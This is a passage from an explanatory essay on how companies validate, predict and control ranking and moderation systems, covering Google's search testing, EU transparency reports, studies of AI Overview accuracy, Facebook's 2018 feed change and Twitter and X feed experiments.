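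Language models can now do most of the checking, which removes much of the time problem Auerbach raised, but people still have to check the models' accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues used a classifier to determine whether web pages supported 12,175 statements, and it classified 47.1% as supported. With that many statements, the margin of sampling error is less than one percentage point. When they compared it with human coders on 100 statements, however, the classifier was too strict, so they corrected the figure to 56.7%, with a range from 45% to 69%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of statements that people checked.

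Validation also goes out of date because the inputs change, a problem engineers call drift. Spammers change their wording, and people start to search for things that didn't exist last month. Google (2008) wrote that every day it received many millions of queries that it had never seen before and would never see again, and that it could never measure anything close to all future queries. A company can detect gradual drift by regularly checking a new sample. One full-time employee can check 10,000 items every month and would probably notice if the error rate rose from 1% to 1.5%. The employee would be much less likely to notice a new kind of scam that fooled the filter completely but made up only one message in 50,000.

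### How Google tests a change

Google's engineers mostly test whether a proposed change makes the results better or worse than before, instead of validating the ranking from scratch each time, which would be harder.

Google's engineers start with a fixed set of queries, such as 15,000 that people have typed. Google combines ratings from about 16,000 human raters into a score called IS, for "information satisfaction". To test a change, engineers run all 15,000 queries through the old and new versions and compare the scores. Search Engine Land reports that Nayak testified this is fast because most changes affect only a few results, and raters have already judged many of the pages. If each query has ten results and a change brings in new pages for 2% of those results, raters need to judge only 3,000 pages instead of 150,000.

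On this measure, losing all of Wikipedia would lower Google's score by about half a point, which Nayak regarded as a large difference. A much smaller loss, such as the disappearance of the best website about kettle repair, would therefore hardly affect the score, even though it would matter a great deal to the people who needed that site.

Raters also compare the old and new results for the same query side by side, choose the better set and say why.

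Promising changes can then go to a live experiment. According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, the company usually starts by giving the new version to 0.1% of people. It compares them with a control group on a long list of measures, including what people click on, how long they take to click and how often they give up on a search.

In court, Nayak described another kind of live experiment, in which each user sees a single list that mixes the results of both versions. In a common method, a coin toss decides which version goes first, and the two then take turns adding their highest-ranked page that isn't already on the list. Suppose the old version's top three pages about kettles are A, B and C, and the new version's are B, D and A. If the old version goes first, it adds A, the new version adds B, the old version adds C and the new version adds D. A click on D then counts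 for the new version. After many searches, the version with more clicks wins.

This method needs fewer searches than a comparison between two groups because it tests both versions on the same person, with the same query, at the same moment. The coin toss also keeps the top position from favoring either version. But no user sees either ranking as a whole, so engineers can't use this method to learn whether the new ranking is repetitive or whether people who see it come back less often. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that Google has "a particular technique" for deciding which side is better, but he did not describe it.

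Google uses more than one method to make some of its decisions. Before it shortened Navboost's record of clicks, it tested the change on a random sample of traffic, in side-by-side comparisons and in a mixed live experiment.

The latest annual counts Google has published are for 2023. Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year* gives the same counts for 2016:

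| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Search quality tests with raters | 130,336 | 719,326 |
| Side-by-side experiments | 18,015 | 124,942 |
| Live experiments | 9,800 | 16,871 |
| Launches | 1,653 | 4,781 |

By 2023 Google was launching about 13 changes a day, and its tests with raters had grown much faster than its live experiments. It had already run more than 17,000 live experiments in 2019, but the number per launch fell from about six in 2016 to about three and a half in 2023.

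These figures are strong evidence against the claim that nobody has time to test anything, but a company can run many tests and still draw wrong conclusions from some of them. If none of the changes in the 16,871 live experiments had made any difference to users, about 420 would still have looked like clear improvements by chance, at the usual statistical standard. Experienced engineers and data scientists at Google also review the results before a launch, which should catch some of these errors. But a dozen other launches may have altered the ranking since the day before, and changes that pass their tests separately can still interact badly.

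### What raters miss and clicks catch

Google's own documents from 2018 and 2021 list weaknesses in the ratings. Raters may not understand technical queries, can't accurately judge how popular something is, and don't always notice that a result is out of date. They also have to guess what the user wanted from the query alone. Somebody who types "mercury" may want the planet, the metal or the singer.

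Even perfect raters would miss patterns that are rare in the test set. An internal Google presentation gives the example of American vets, some of whom put "DVM" (Doctor of Veterinary Medicine) after their names. For queries beginning with "dr", Google ranked pages with "dvm" in the title too low. The set of 15,000 queries contained only a couple of relevant examples, too few for engineers to notice a pattern. Google's click data contained about a million, roughly as many as the human ratings Google had for all of search.

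So clicks can reveal rare failures that would take raters years to find, and someone who clicks, unlike a rater, knows what they were looking for. But a click doesn't come with an explanation. Google's *Logging & Ranking*, the notes for an internal talk, states that the company's logs "do not contain explicit value judgments". To infer them, engineers start with a small amount of data in which people have said which results are good, look at how users behaved towards those results, and assume that similar behaviour elsewhere means the same thing. If someone clicks on three results, for example, probably all three were bad, because someone who had found a good one would have stopped. The engineer then has to work out which of the three was the most promising.

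The speaker said that Google had worked on this translation fairly steadily for more than 15 years and still got only statistical correlations, nothing really reliable. The speaker was trying to persuade colleagues that click logs were central to the company, and so had good reason to make them sound more dependable. Another internal Google presentation, discussing live experiments, calls the link between users' behavior and the quality of results "tenuous" and warns that individual examples are hard to interpret.

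The two methods also depend on each other. Engineers use ratings to work out what clicks mean, and clicks to find what the ratings left out. For example, if raters consistently prefer pages that look professional, engineers may learn to read clicks on those pages as signs of satisfaction. The clicks would then seem to confirm the raters' judgement without being independent evidence for it.

### The missing answer key

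Developers can test a spam filter against labelled messages, but they have no equivalent answer key for search rankings. Even people who enter the same query want different things from the results.

The Google presentation that calls the link tenuous lists 18 aspects of search quality, including relevance, freshness, popularity, authority, diversity of topics, privacy and "social fairness". The slide ends with "Capturing everything in a metric is tough!" Some of these aspects conflict. The most popular page about a medical treatment may not be the most authoritative, and a diverse list has to leave out some of the most relevant pages.

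Take two possible rankings for a search about knee pain. Ranking 1 scores 0.8 for relevance and 0.3 for diversity, because most of its pages recommend the same exercises. Ranking 2 scores 0.7 for both. The winner depends on how much the company cares about each:

| Weight on relevance | Weight on diversity | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

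People can agree on the four measurements and still disagree about which ranking is better, because they weight the measurements differently. More raters and more clicks would make the measurements more accurate but wouldn't determine the weights. Somebody at the company has to choose those, or choose a test that contains them implicitly. For example, a live experiment that counts clicks gives no weight to what people would have liked to know but didn't think of clicking on.

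Google's engineers have dealt with this partly by answering an easier question: which results will users click? In slides quoted by Search Engine Land, they describe predicting those results, boosting them, and then patching the problems this causes with relevance and page quality. Engineers can check click predictions by waiting a day and seeing what people clicked on. They say in the slides that showing people what they want to click is not the ultimate goal, because it would promote clickbait and push official pages down. But it is close to the goal, and Google can measure it extremely well.

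This seems a sensible way to run a search engine, but it changes what "validated" means. Google can establish that a new version predicts clicks better or that its raters prefer it. Whether the ranking is good depends on whether clicks and raters' judgments measure the right things, and even 2,500 years of checking results might not settle that. Auerbach attributed the difficulty to the number of classifications, but for ranking, the lack of an agreed standard is the bigger problem.

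### What platforms report about their own errors

Content moderation is closer to Auerbach's question because, in principle, a post either breaks a platform's rules or doesn't. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires companies to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. The first reports to use a common template cover the second half of 2025.

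*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the reports of the eight largest social media platforms. Over six months, the platforms submitted 630 million individual decisions to an EU database. One person reviewing one decision a minute would need more than 5,000 working years to check them all. The table shows figures that six of the platforms reported themselves. Its second column counts the actions each platform took on its own initiative against content that broke its terms.

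| Platform | Actions (millions) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 172 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.520 |
| Instagram | 56 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.730 |
| Pinterest | 184 | 0.920 | 0.960 | 0.930 |
| TikTok | 259 | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| X | 21 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| YouTube (without ads) | 30 | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 |

Facebook's systems have perfect accuracy but a recall of 0.52, which means they miss nearly half of what they should catch. The misses barely lower accuracy because the vast majority of posts break no rule, and each one correctly left alone counts as a success. Precision is more informative about wrongful removals. If Facebook's precision of 0.96 held for all 172 million actions, about 7 million of them would have been mistakes.

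YouTube's figures are an extreme case. Applied to a million videos, they would mean that 10,800 break the rules and the system removes 19, 16 of them correctly. It would miss almost every violation but still treat 98.9% of the videos correctly. To one decimal place, a system that removed nothing would be just as accurate. YouTube's real systems are unlikely to be this bad, given that the company also reported 30 million actions. It may define recall in an unusual way, or the three figures may cover different sets of videos.

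Trujillo and colleagues found that a platform's own report and the EU database didn't always give the same number of moderation decisions. TikTok reported 259 million own-initiative actions but had sent only 169 million to the database. The European Commission nevertheless says that the common template makes it easy to compare volumes across platforms. The law also requires platforms to report accuracy in each official language, which is where errors affecting a small group would show up. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X reported on seven, Pinterest on none, and TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead.

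The law also doesn't define accuracy. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that a platform could count as accurate every removal that nobody successfully appealed. With 47,000 successful appeals against a million removals, it would report an accuracy of 95.3%. If it had rejected half of those appeals, it would report about 97.7%, even though its removal decisions were no better. Having experts review a random sample would be a much better test, but it costs more.

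Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose using appeals in another way. Most people whose posts a platform removes never appeal, so successful appeals can't show how many removals were wrong, but they do give a minimum. If a platform has promised that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, and it has reversed 4.7% of them on appeal, it has broken its promise unless more than 36% of those reversals were mistakes or gestures of goodwill.

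The argument works only in one direction, because a low number of reversals may mean either that the platform makes few mistakes or that people have given up appealing. It also depends on the platform having made a promise, which the law doesn't require. Agarwal and colleagues didn't apply the method to Meta's own records, but they cite European Commission figures for all platforms together. Over two years, users contested about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

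One can read outside appeals in the same way. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports on disputes about suspected scams that users had reported and platforms had left online. The 86% figure means that platforms had left up at least about 860 posts that broke their own rules. It doesn't show that platforms misjudge 86% of all reported scams, since people are more likely to pursue a case they expect to win.

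### How accurate are Google's AI Overviews?

Google now puts an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, above the links for many searches. An answer to a factual question can be right or wrong, so it should be easier to validate than a ranking.

The New York Times asked Oumi, a company that builds tools for AI models, to test Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 factual questions. According to the newspaper's article, which the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. One wrong answer gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. With this many questions, the margin of error from sampling is about one percentage point, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

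The larger uncertainty is which searches the result applies to. The questions came from SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI built to be difficult. OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. A Google spokesperson objected that the test contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Overviews may well do better on ordinary factual questions, but they may do worse on questions that don't have a short answer.

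The newspaper also calculated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, by applying the error rate to more than 5 trillion searches a year, as if every search produced an Overview. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. Applying the error rate only to that share of searches lowers the estimate from about 51 million wrong answers an hour to about 7 million. The lower estimate still depends on the assumption that people ask Google the kind of questions in SimpleQA.

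Several researchers have also checked whether the pages that an Overview cites support what it says:

| | Searches | Supported statements |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Popular searches | 89% |
| Oumi | Difficult factual questions | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | 57% |

The gap is partly due to the questions and partly to the rules for judging support. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages and counted it as supported even if the pages put it in vaguer terms, while Oumi used only the passages that Google's links pointed to. Most of the claims that Xu and colleagues counted as unsupported were absent from the sources. The sources contradicted 2.7% of all claims, such as one that Artemis II would orbit the Moon, when it was going to loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

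Support and correctness can also move in opposite directions. Oumi's accuracy figure rose between October and February, but so did the share of correct answers whose sources didn't fully support them, from 37% to 56%. A team at Google that measured only correctness or only support would have missed the change in the other.

Agnoli and colleagues tested Overviews on 3,611 health questions in September 2026. Their grader gave the answers 54% of the available points for accuracy. The answers lost points mostly for leaving out things that physicians expected. On a general check for factual errors, 93% of the answers passed. But for 2,065 of the answers, physicians had written a specific false or dangerous claim that a bad answer might contain, such as advice to test a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. When the grader checked for those claims, it found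 them in 22% of these answers, including many that had passed the general check.

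## Can companies predict and control the effects of their ranking systems?

Google's engineers can't tell from tests with raters and live users how website owners will respond to a new ranking, or whether it will gradually change what users believe. Auerbach's complaint about code that companies can't control largely concerns such effects.

Controlling a ranking system can mean three things. The first is changing an output, for instance by lowering the scores of pages with few links. The second is predicting how that change will affect the rest of the ranking and the people who react to it. The third and hardest is choosing an effect on society, such as less hostility between supporters of rival parties, and bringing it about.

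A company can change its ranking system's outputs without being able to predict or control the effects. An engineer who moves the midpoint of one of Google's hand-crafted curves can calculate every page's new score in advance. But the engineer can't use the formula to predict how many site owners will react by buying links, and it is even less useful for predicting whether people will end up better informed.

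### Thirty points for a comment

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company's feed would encourage people to interact with friends and family instead of passively watching videos. He said research had shown this was better for their well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, describe another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and Facebook feared people would eventually leave. Its teams studied the decline but "never really figured out why metrics declined", a data scientist later wrote.

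Facebook measured the success of the new feed with a point system for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30. Multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Here are two invented posts, without the multipliers:

| Post | Likes | Significant comments | Points |
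|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a new puppy | 200 | 5 | 350 |
| Insult aimed at a whole nationality | 40 | 30 | 940 |

The insult earns more points even if all 30 people commented to say how disgusting it was.

Facebook correctly predicted some effects of the ranking change. It expected people to spend less time on the platform, and they did. It warned that publishers would probably suffer, and in the first half of 2018 BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% and Breitbart's by 46%. In tests that August, the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day.

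The company seems to have been less prepared for what publishers and politicians would do to win those points. That summer, many users told Facebook in surveys that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. He cited a BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

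BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, and a political party may want to blame an algorithm for its own insults. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Facebook pages about Spanish politics, but that count began in late 2017, before the ranking change and during a crisis over Catalan independence. Facebook's own data scientists are more convincing. They concluded that the new ranking's heavy reliance on reshares made angry voices more prominent, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

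They also found a part of the ranking they could adjust, a boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it to other subjects. She told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

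James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the 2018 change might backfire. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain Facebook's decision in 2020, when the company had a tested remedy for at least part of the problem and was worried about the downsides of using it.

### What a test on a few users can't measure

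One likely reason Facebook's tests didn't prepare it for the reaction is that a small experiment changes what some people read without changing what anybody writes. Suppose a party has 100,000 followers and each of its posts normally reaches 10% of them, or 10,000 people. Facebook tests a new ranking on 1% of users, including 1,000 of the party's followers, and each angry post reaches 20% of those 1,000. Each angry post now reaches 9,900 people outside the test and 200 inside it, or 10,100 in all, an increase nobody at the party would notice. After a full launch, each angry post reaches 20,000 people, and the party has a good reason to write more of them.

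Engineers could measure the reaction by launching the new ranking in one country, where publishers and parties would feel its full effect. By 2020 Facebook was making some ranking changes in single countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Such a trial takes longer because parties need time to notice what works. Its results also may not apply elsewhere, since Polish parties may react differently from Indian ones. It would still have been a better guide to how politicians might respond than a test on scattered users.

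### Twitter's untouched one per cent

When Twitter introduced a learned ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the old timeline, which showed the newest posts first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used this group to test whether the ranking favoured some politicians over others. The researchers, several of whom worked at Twitter, compared the group's nearly two million daily active accounts with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline.

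Their measure of amplification was

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{share of ranked-timeline users reached}}{\text{share of newest-first users reached}} - 1$$

A party's amplification would be 50% if its posts reached 15% of users with the ranked timeline and 10% of users without it. The researchers applied this measure to 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries, using posts from April to August 2020. In Canada, amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives, and in Britain it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main right-wing party was amplified more than the main left-wing party in six of the countries, and in Germany the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Parties on the far left and far right were generally amplified less than moderate ones.

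When Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians individually, however, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose each party has two politicians, and each politician reaches 10 users on the old timeline and 20 on the ranked one, an amplification of 100%. On the old timeline, no user sees both politicians from the same party, so each party reaches 20 users. On the ranked timeline, the two left-wing politicians reach the same 20 users, while the two right-wing politicians reach 40 users between them. The left-wing party's amplification is therefore 0% and the right-wing party's is 100%.

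Random assignment lets researchers detect an effect without knowing how it arises. The two groups differ only by chance and by the timeline they received, so if the groups are large, a big gap between them must come from the timeline. A medical trial can likewise establish that a drug lowers blood pressure before anyone knows how. Twitter's groups weren't fully separate, because people with the old timeline also saw posts that others had found through the ranking and shared. Huszár and colleagues expected this to make the measured gap smaller than the true effect.

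The researchers didn't establish why the right gained more. They suggested that parties might use Twitter differently, but left the question for later research. Engineers who wanted to change the result would need to know the cause. If right-wing posts were attracting more replies, engineers could give replies less weight. If right-wing users were simply more active, the same adjustment might do little, or might mostly help some other group.

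This supports Auerbach better than anything in the Facebook case. Twitter had the code, the trained models and an exceptionally good experiment, and its researchers still couldn't explain the effect. But they could measure it, and Twitter could have done so earlier, because it was already comparing the two groups to improve the ranking before anyone published a comparison of political parties.

### Turning the hostility down

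Researchers outside the companies have since shown that changing a feed can have an effect they predicted. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's help in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). Their browser extension intercepted the feed and sent it to a language model. The model gave each political post one point for each of eight attitudes it contained, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. Posts with at least four points counted as polarising.

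The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the feeds stayed unchanged for the first three. Of the 1,256 Americans who finished it, 727 were in an experiment that tested showing fewer polarising posts and 529 were in one that tested showing more. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds kept their original order. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the opposing party, from 0 to 100 degrees.

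| | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Change in warmth afterwards | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Margin of error (95%) | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Two degrees is small, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that partisan hostility in the United States normally takes about three years to change by that much. Both margins of error extend almost to zero, so the true effects could be tiny. It's also unclear how long they would last. Participants felt less angry and less sad while using the gentler feed, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

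Facebook was cautious in 2020 because engagement might fall. Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they shared or liked posts, and concluded that any effect on engagement would be small. But people with the gentler feed shared 0.46% of posts, against 0.74% in the control group. A drop of more than a third would matter a great deal to Facebook if it were real, and a company with millions of users could easily test whether it is.

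Like any small test, this experiment could not show how writers would adapt to a new ranking, because nobody who writes on X had a reason to change their style for 727 browser extensions. If X adopted the gentler ranking for everyone, campaigners would presumably look for posts that still provoked readers but scored only three points.

### Switching it on, switching it off

Another experiment on X compared the company's own ranking with a chronological feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Nature, 2026) randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of both starting and stopping its use.

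People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed with the chronological feed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalties and their feelings about the other party did not change measurably.

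None of these opinions changed significantly among people who switched the ranking off. To find out why, Gauthier and colleagues checked which accounts people followed. At the end, 11.7% of those who had switched the ranking on followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had kept the chronological feed. People who turn the ranking off still follow the accounts they found through it, so they keep seeing posts from those accounts.

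If this explanation is right, removing a ranking doesn't undo its effects. The evidence is fairly good but not conclusive. The researchers had data on followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. People who had chosen that feed may also react differently from other people, in ways that age, education and the other recorded characteristics don't reveal.

The explanation also helps make sense of an earlier result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave some users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. The change greatly altered the political content that these users saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The experiment only tested switching the ranking off for people who had been following accounts with its help for years,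 but most people read the result as good news about the algorithm.

Meta also changed its ranking during the experiment, which makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers compared a chronological feed with whatever ranking Meta was using at the time. To use invented numbers, suppose the normal ranking shows people 20 misleading posts a week and a chronological feed shows them 12. If the company is worried about the election, it might adjust its ranking to show 12 as well. The researchers may then find no difference in attitudes between the two groups, but they will not have learned how the normal ranking affects attitudes.

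Facebook had also reduced the boost for reshared civic posts that spring, before the election study. So the study couldn't have measured the effects of the 2018 ranking that had alarmed Facebook's data scientists, even if Meta had changed nothing in the autumn. Gauthier and colleagues warn that platforms can change their algorithms during a study without researchers noticing, and this applies to their own experiment on X too.

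### "I can't tell what is going to happen"

Google's helpful content system was supposed to favour pages written for people over pages written to rank well in search. According to Haynes (2024), a search consultant, it was a learned model trained on examples of helpful and unhelpful results. On 14 September 2023 Google began rolling out an update to the system, and many small sites lost most of their visitors. Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reported that when site owners protested, Google maintained that the update was working as it should and that the company wouldn't reverse it.

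In March 2024 Google removed its separate helpfulness classifier and made judgements of helpfulness part of its main ranking system. Many sites that had already lost traffic then lost more. In May John Mueller, who speaks for Google to site owners, said that such sites could recover and even grow with a lot of work over time, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Sites Hit By The Old Helpful Content Update Can Recover & Grow* (2024).

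That October, Google invited about 20 of the owners to its headquarters. It had chosen them from more than 13,000 submissions, PPC Land (2024) reported, and many had lost between 70% and 100% of their traffic. Danny Sullivan, Google's liaison to site owners, told them that their content wasn't the problem. Pandu Nayak, who had explained the ranking system in court a year earlier, said he suspected that they were producing a lot of great content that Google wasn't showing to users. But he wouldn't promise that they would recover "because I can't tell what is going to happen." These remarks come from the owners' accounts of the day, and Search Engine Roundtable (2024), which collected them, warns that some may be inaccurate.

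PPC Land's *Google's Web Creator Summit* (2024) reports that Google's engineers couldn't identify exactly why some sites had lost their rankings, even though they had been debugging searches that the sites' owners sent in. Google doesn't seem to have said this publicly, but the owners recalled its staff repeatedly asking them how to tell a good site from spam, which suggests that the engineers didn't already know.

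The owners also argued with a senior Google scientist, who insisted that Google lowers the ranking of individual pages, never of an entire site. They replied that their entire sites had dropped in a single night. Both sides may have been right, because Google changed the system between the drop and the argument. Its documentation from March 2024, six months after the drop, describes judging the helpfulness of individual pages.

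Google could presumably have moved any one of these sites back up by hand, but it needed a rule that would restore thousands of good sites without restoring the spam. Such a rule is much harder to find if engineers don't know what the model got wrong. Haynes thinks that most of the affected sites existed only to make money and deserved to fall. If so, reversing the whole update would have made many results worse.

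Google could probably have listed the biggest losers before the launch by comparing how often each site appeared in the old and new results for a large set of past queries. A person would still have had to visit the sites to judge which of them deserved to lose. A live experiment probably wouldn't have revealed the damage. If a site gets 1,000 visitors a day from Google and the experiment covers 0.1% of searches, the site would lose at most about one visitor a day during the test.

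Few sites recovered quickly. Search Engine Roundtable's *22% Of Sites Hit By Google's Helpful Content Update Are Up 20%+* (2024) reports figures from the search consultant Glenn Gabe, who was tracking about 400 affected sites. In November 2024, he found that 22% had gained at least 20% since an update in August, while another 13% had dropped further. A 20% gain would still leave a site that had lost most of its visitors well below its earlier traffic. For example, a site that had fallen from 1,000 visitors a day to 220 would rise to 264.

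Larger recoveries came in July 2025, during another update. In *The June 2025 Google Core Algorithm Update* (2025), Gabe's firm, GSQi, described how some sites regained all or nearly all of what they had lost, many regained only part of it, and others fell again. By then, almost two years after the original update, some owners had given up. Google had evidently changed something that mattered to these sites, so its engineers had some ability to affect how they ranked. But Nayak had been right not to promise anything, since similar sites moved in opposite directions.

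Google may soon have to predict the effects of more of its ranking changes before making them. In June 2026 the British competition regulator, the CMA (2026), ordered it to give publishers sufficient notice of important ranking changes and a way to raise concerns about them. The CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) also requires Google to report to the regulator if 50 publishers comment on a change within 30 business days. Gabe (2026), in *Twas The Core Before Core*, believes this is why Google has announced its December 2026 update ahead of time. Announcing a large update early will be easier for Google than recognising in advance that a change its engineers consider minor will ruin a few hundred small sites.

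### Unknowable, known late or tolerated?

A company can often foresee what kind of effect its ranking system will have without knowing the details. The best argument for calling such effects unknowable is that they depend on decisions people haven't made yet. In January 2018 the Polish party hadn't decided to write more insults, so Facebook couldn't have found that decision in its code or data. But if comments earn 30 points, somebody will write posts to provoke comments. Lars Backstrom, the Facebook vice-president in charge of ranking, said in 2021 that people will exploit any optimisation in some way. Facebook could have assumed this in 2018 and watched for it from the first day.

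Twitter's study gives the best example of an effect that the company could have known about sooner. The held-back group existed from 2016, but the published comparison of parties uses posts from 2020. Companies usually notice first what they already measure, and Twitter had more reason to measure whether people enjoyed the ranking than which parties gained from it. Four years is a long delay if people keep following the accounts they found through a ranking. Norbert Wiener's fear of finding out too late applies here, even though Twitter didn't have to understand the machine to find the effect.

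The strongest evidence that a company knew about an effect and tolerated it is Stepanov's account of the meeting with Zuckerberg. Facebook knew about the harm and had a remedy that had worked on some subjects, but it made wider use of the remedy conditional on engagement. Google's refusal to reverse its update looks similar, except that Google knew of no way to help the good sites without also helping the bad ones, whereas Facebook was protecting a measure of its own success.

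Auerbach was right to warn against assuming that companies intend everything their systems do. Nobody at Facebook seems to have wanted Polish politics to become nastier. But "can't control" is a poor description of the period after the company learned of this effect. If control means producing only the intended result, governments don't control taxes either, yet we still expect them to change a tax when they learn it is doing harm.

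Ranking companies could improve their chances of detecting a change's effects early. They could withhold every major change from a group of users, as Twitter did, and use that group to measure effects on politics and publishers as well as engagement. They could also try the change in one country first and decide beforehand what result would make them reverse it. Zuckerberg set a condition in 2020, but it concerned how much engagement Facebook would give up for the remedy, not how much harm it would accept without one.

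## What can outsiders find out about a ranking system?

Twitter's researchers measured which parties their ranking favoured without knowing why it favoured them. Outsiders can sometimes do the same, so an audit (an examination by someone other than the team that runs the system) may be possible even when engineers can't explain a ranking. The auditor still needs something to examine. Anyone can type queries into a search engine, but auditors can get internal records, source code and trained models only if the company hands them over or a court or regulator makes it do so.

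Auditors have so far nearly always worked from the outside. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 studies that audited algorithms. Only one of those studies inspected source code, and it examined news apps, not a platform's recommendations.

### Rivals on page four

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. *Antitrust* (2017), the Commission's summary of the decision, lists the evidence, which included 5.2 terabytes of actual Google search results from about 1.7 billion queries. Google put its own service at or near the top of the results, while even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on page four.

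To work out how much this hurt the rivals, the Commission looked at clicks. The ten ordinary results on the first page received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, and the first result on page two received about 1%. Relevance alone could not explain the difference, because moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half.

Traffic to the sites changed accordingly:

| | Growth of Google's own service | Sudden fall at certain rivals |
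|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 45-fold | 85% |
| Germany | 35-fold | up to 92% |
| France | 19-fold | 80% |

The Commission concluded that other factors could not explain the sudden falls. But a poor comparison site deserves a low ranking, and search results alone can't show whether these sites were poor. The decision also relied on the system's design. Google's ranking algorithms contained criteria that demoted rival comparison services, and Google did not apply those algorithms to its own service. A 2006 internal document stated that the early version of Google's service "simply doesn't work", which made it harder to attribute the service's later success to quality.

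So the Commission had to understand part of the design, but it didn't need to explain how any particular rival got its score. This was a fairly easy case, because the practice began in 2008, seven years before RankBrain, and a demotion that engineers have written down is easier to find than one that a model has learned. But an exemption for Google's own service would be just as easy to find today. The Commission ordered Google to apply the same methods to rivals as to its own service and left the company to work out how. The EU Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024, according to *Google fined €2.42B for favouring its own shopping service*.

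Few outsiders could assemble 1.7 billion searches, but many questions need far fewer. Xu and colleagues needed about 55,000 to estimate how often Google shows an AI Overview.

### Test accounts and donated feeds

A social media feed is different for every user, so an outsider has to see it through somebody's account. Researchers can open their own accounts and control the activity on them. They might have 20 new accounts follow left-wing politicians and 20 follow right-wing ones, then compare the posts that each group gets from accounts it doesn't follow. They need several accounts of each kind because two identical accounts may get different posts by chance.

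Bekavac and Mayer mention an audit of this kind from the 2024 US presidential election, which found a right-leaning bias in the default feeds of new accounts on X. The audit is good evidence of what X shows new users, but weaker evidence of what it shows users with years of activity, because the ranking depends heavily on what a user has done before.

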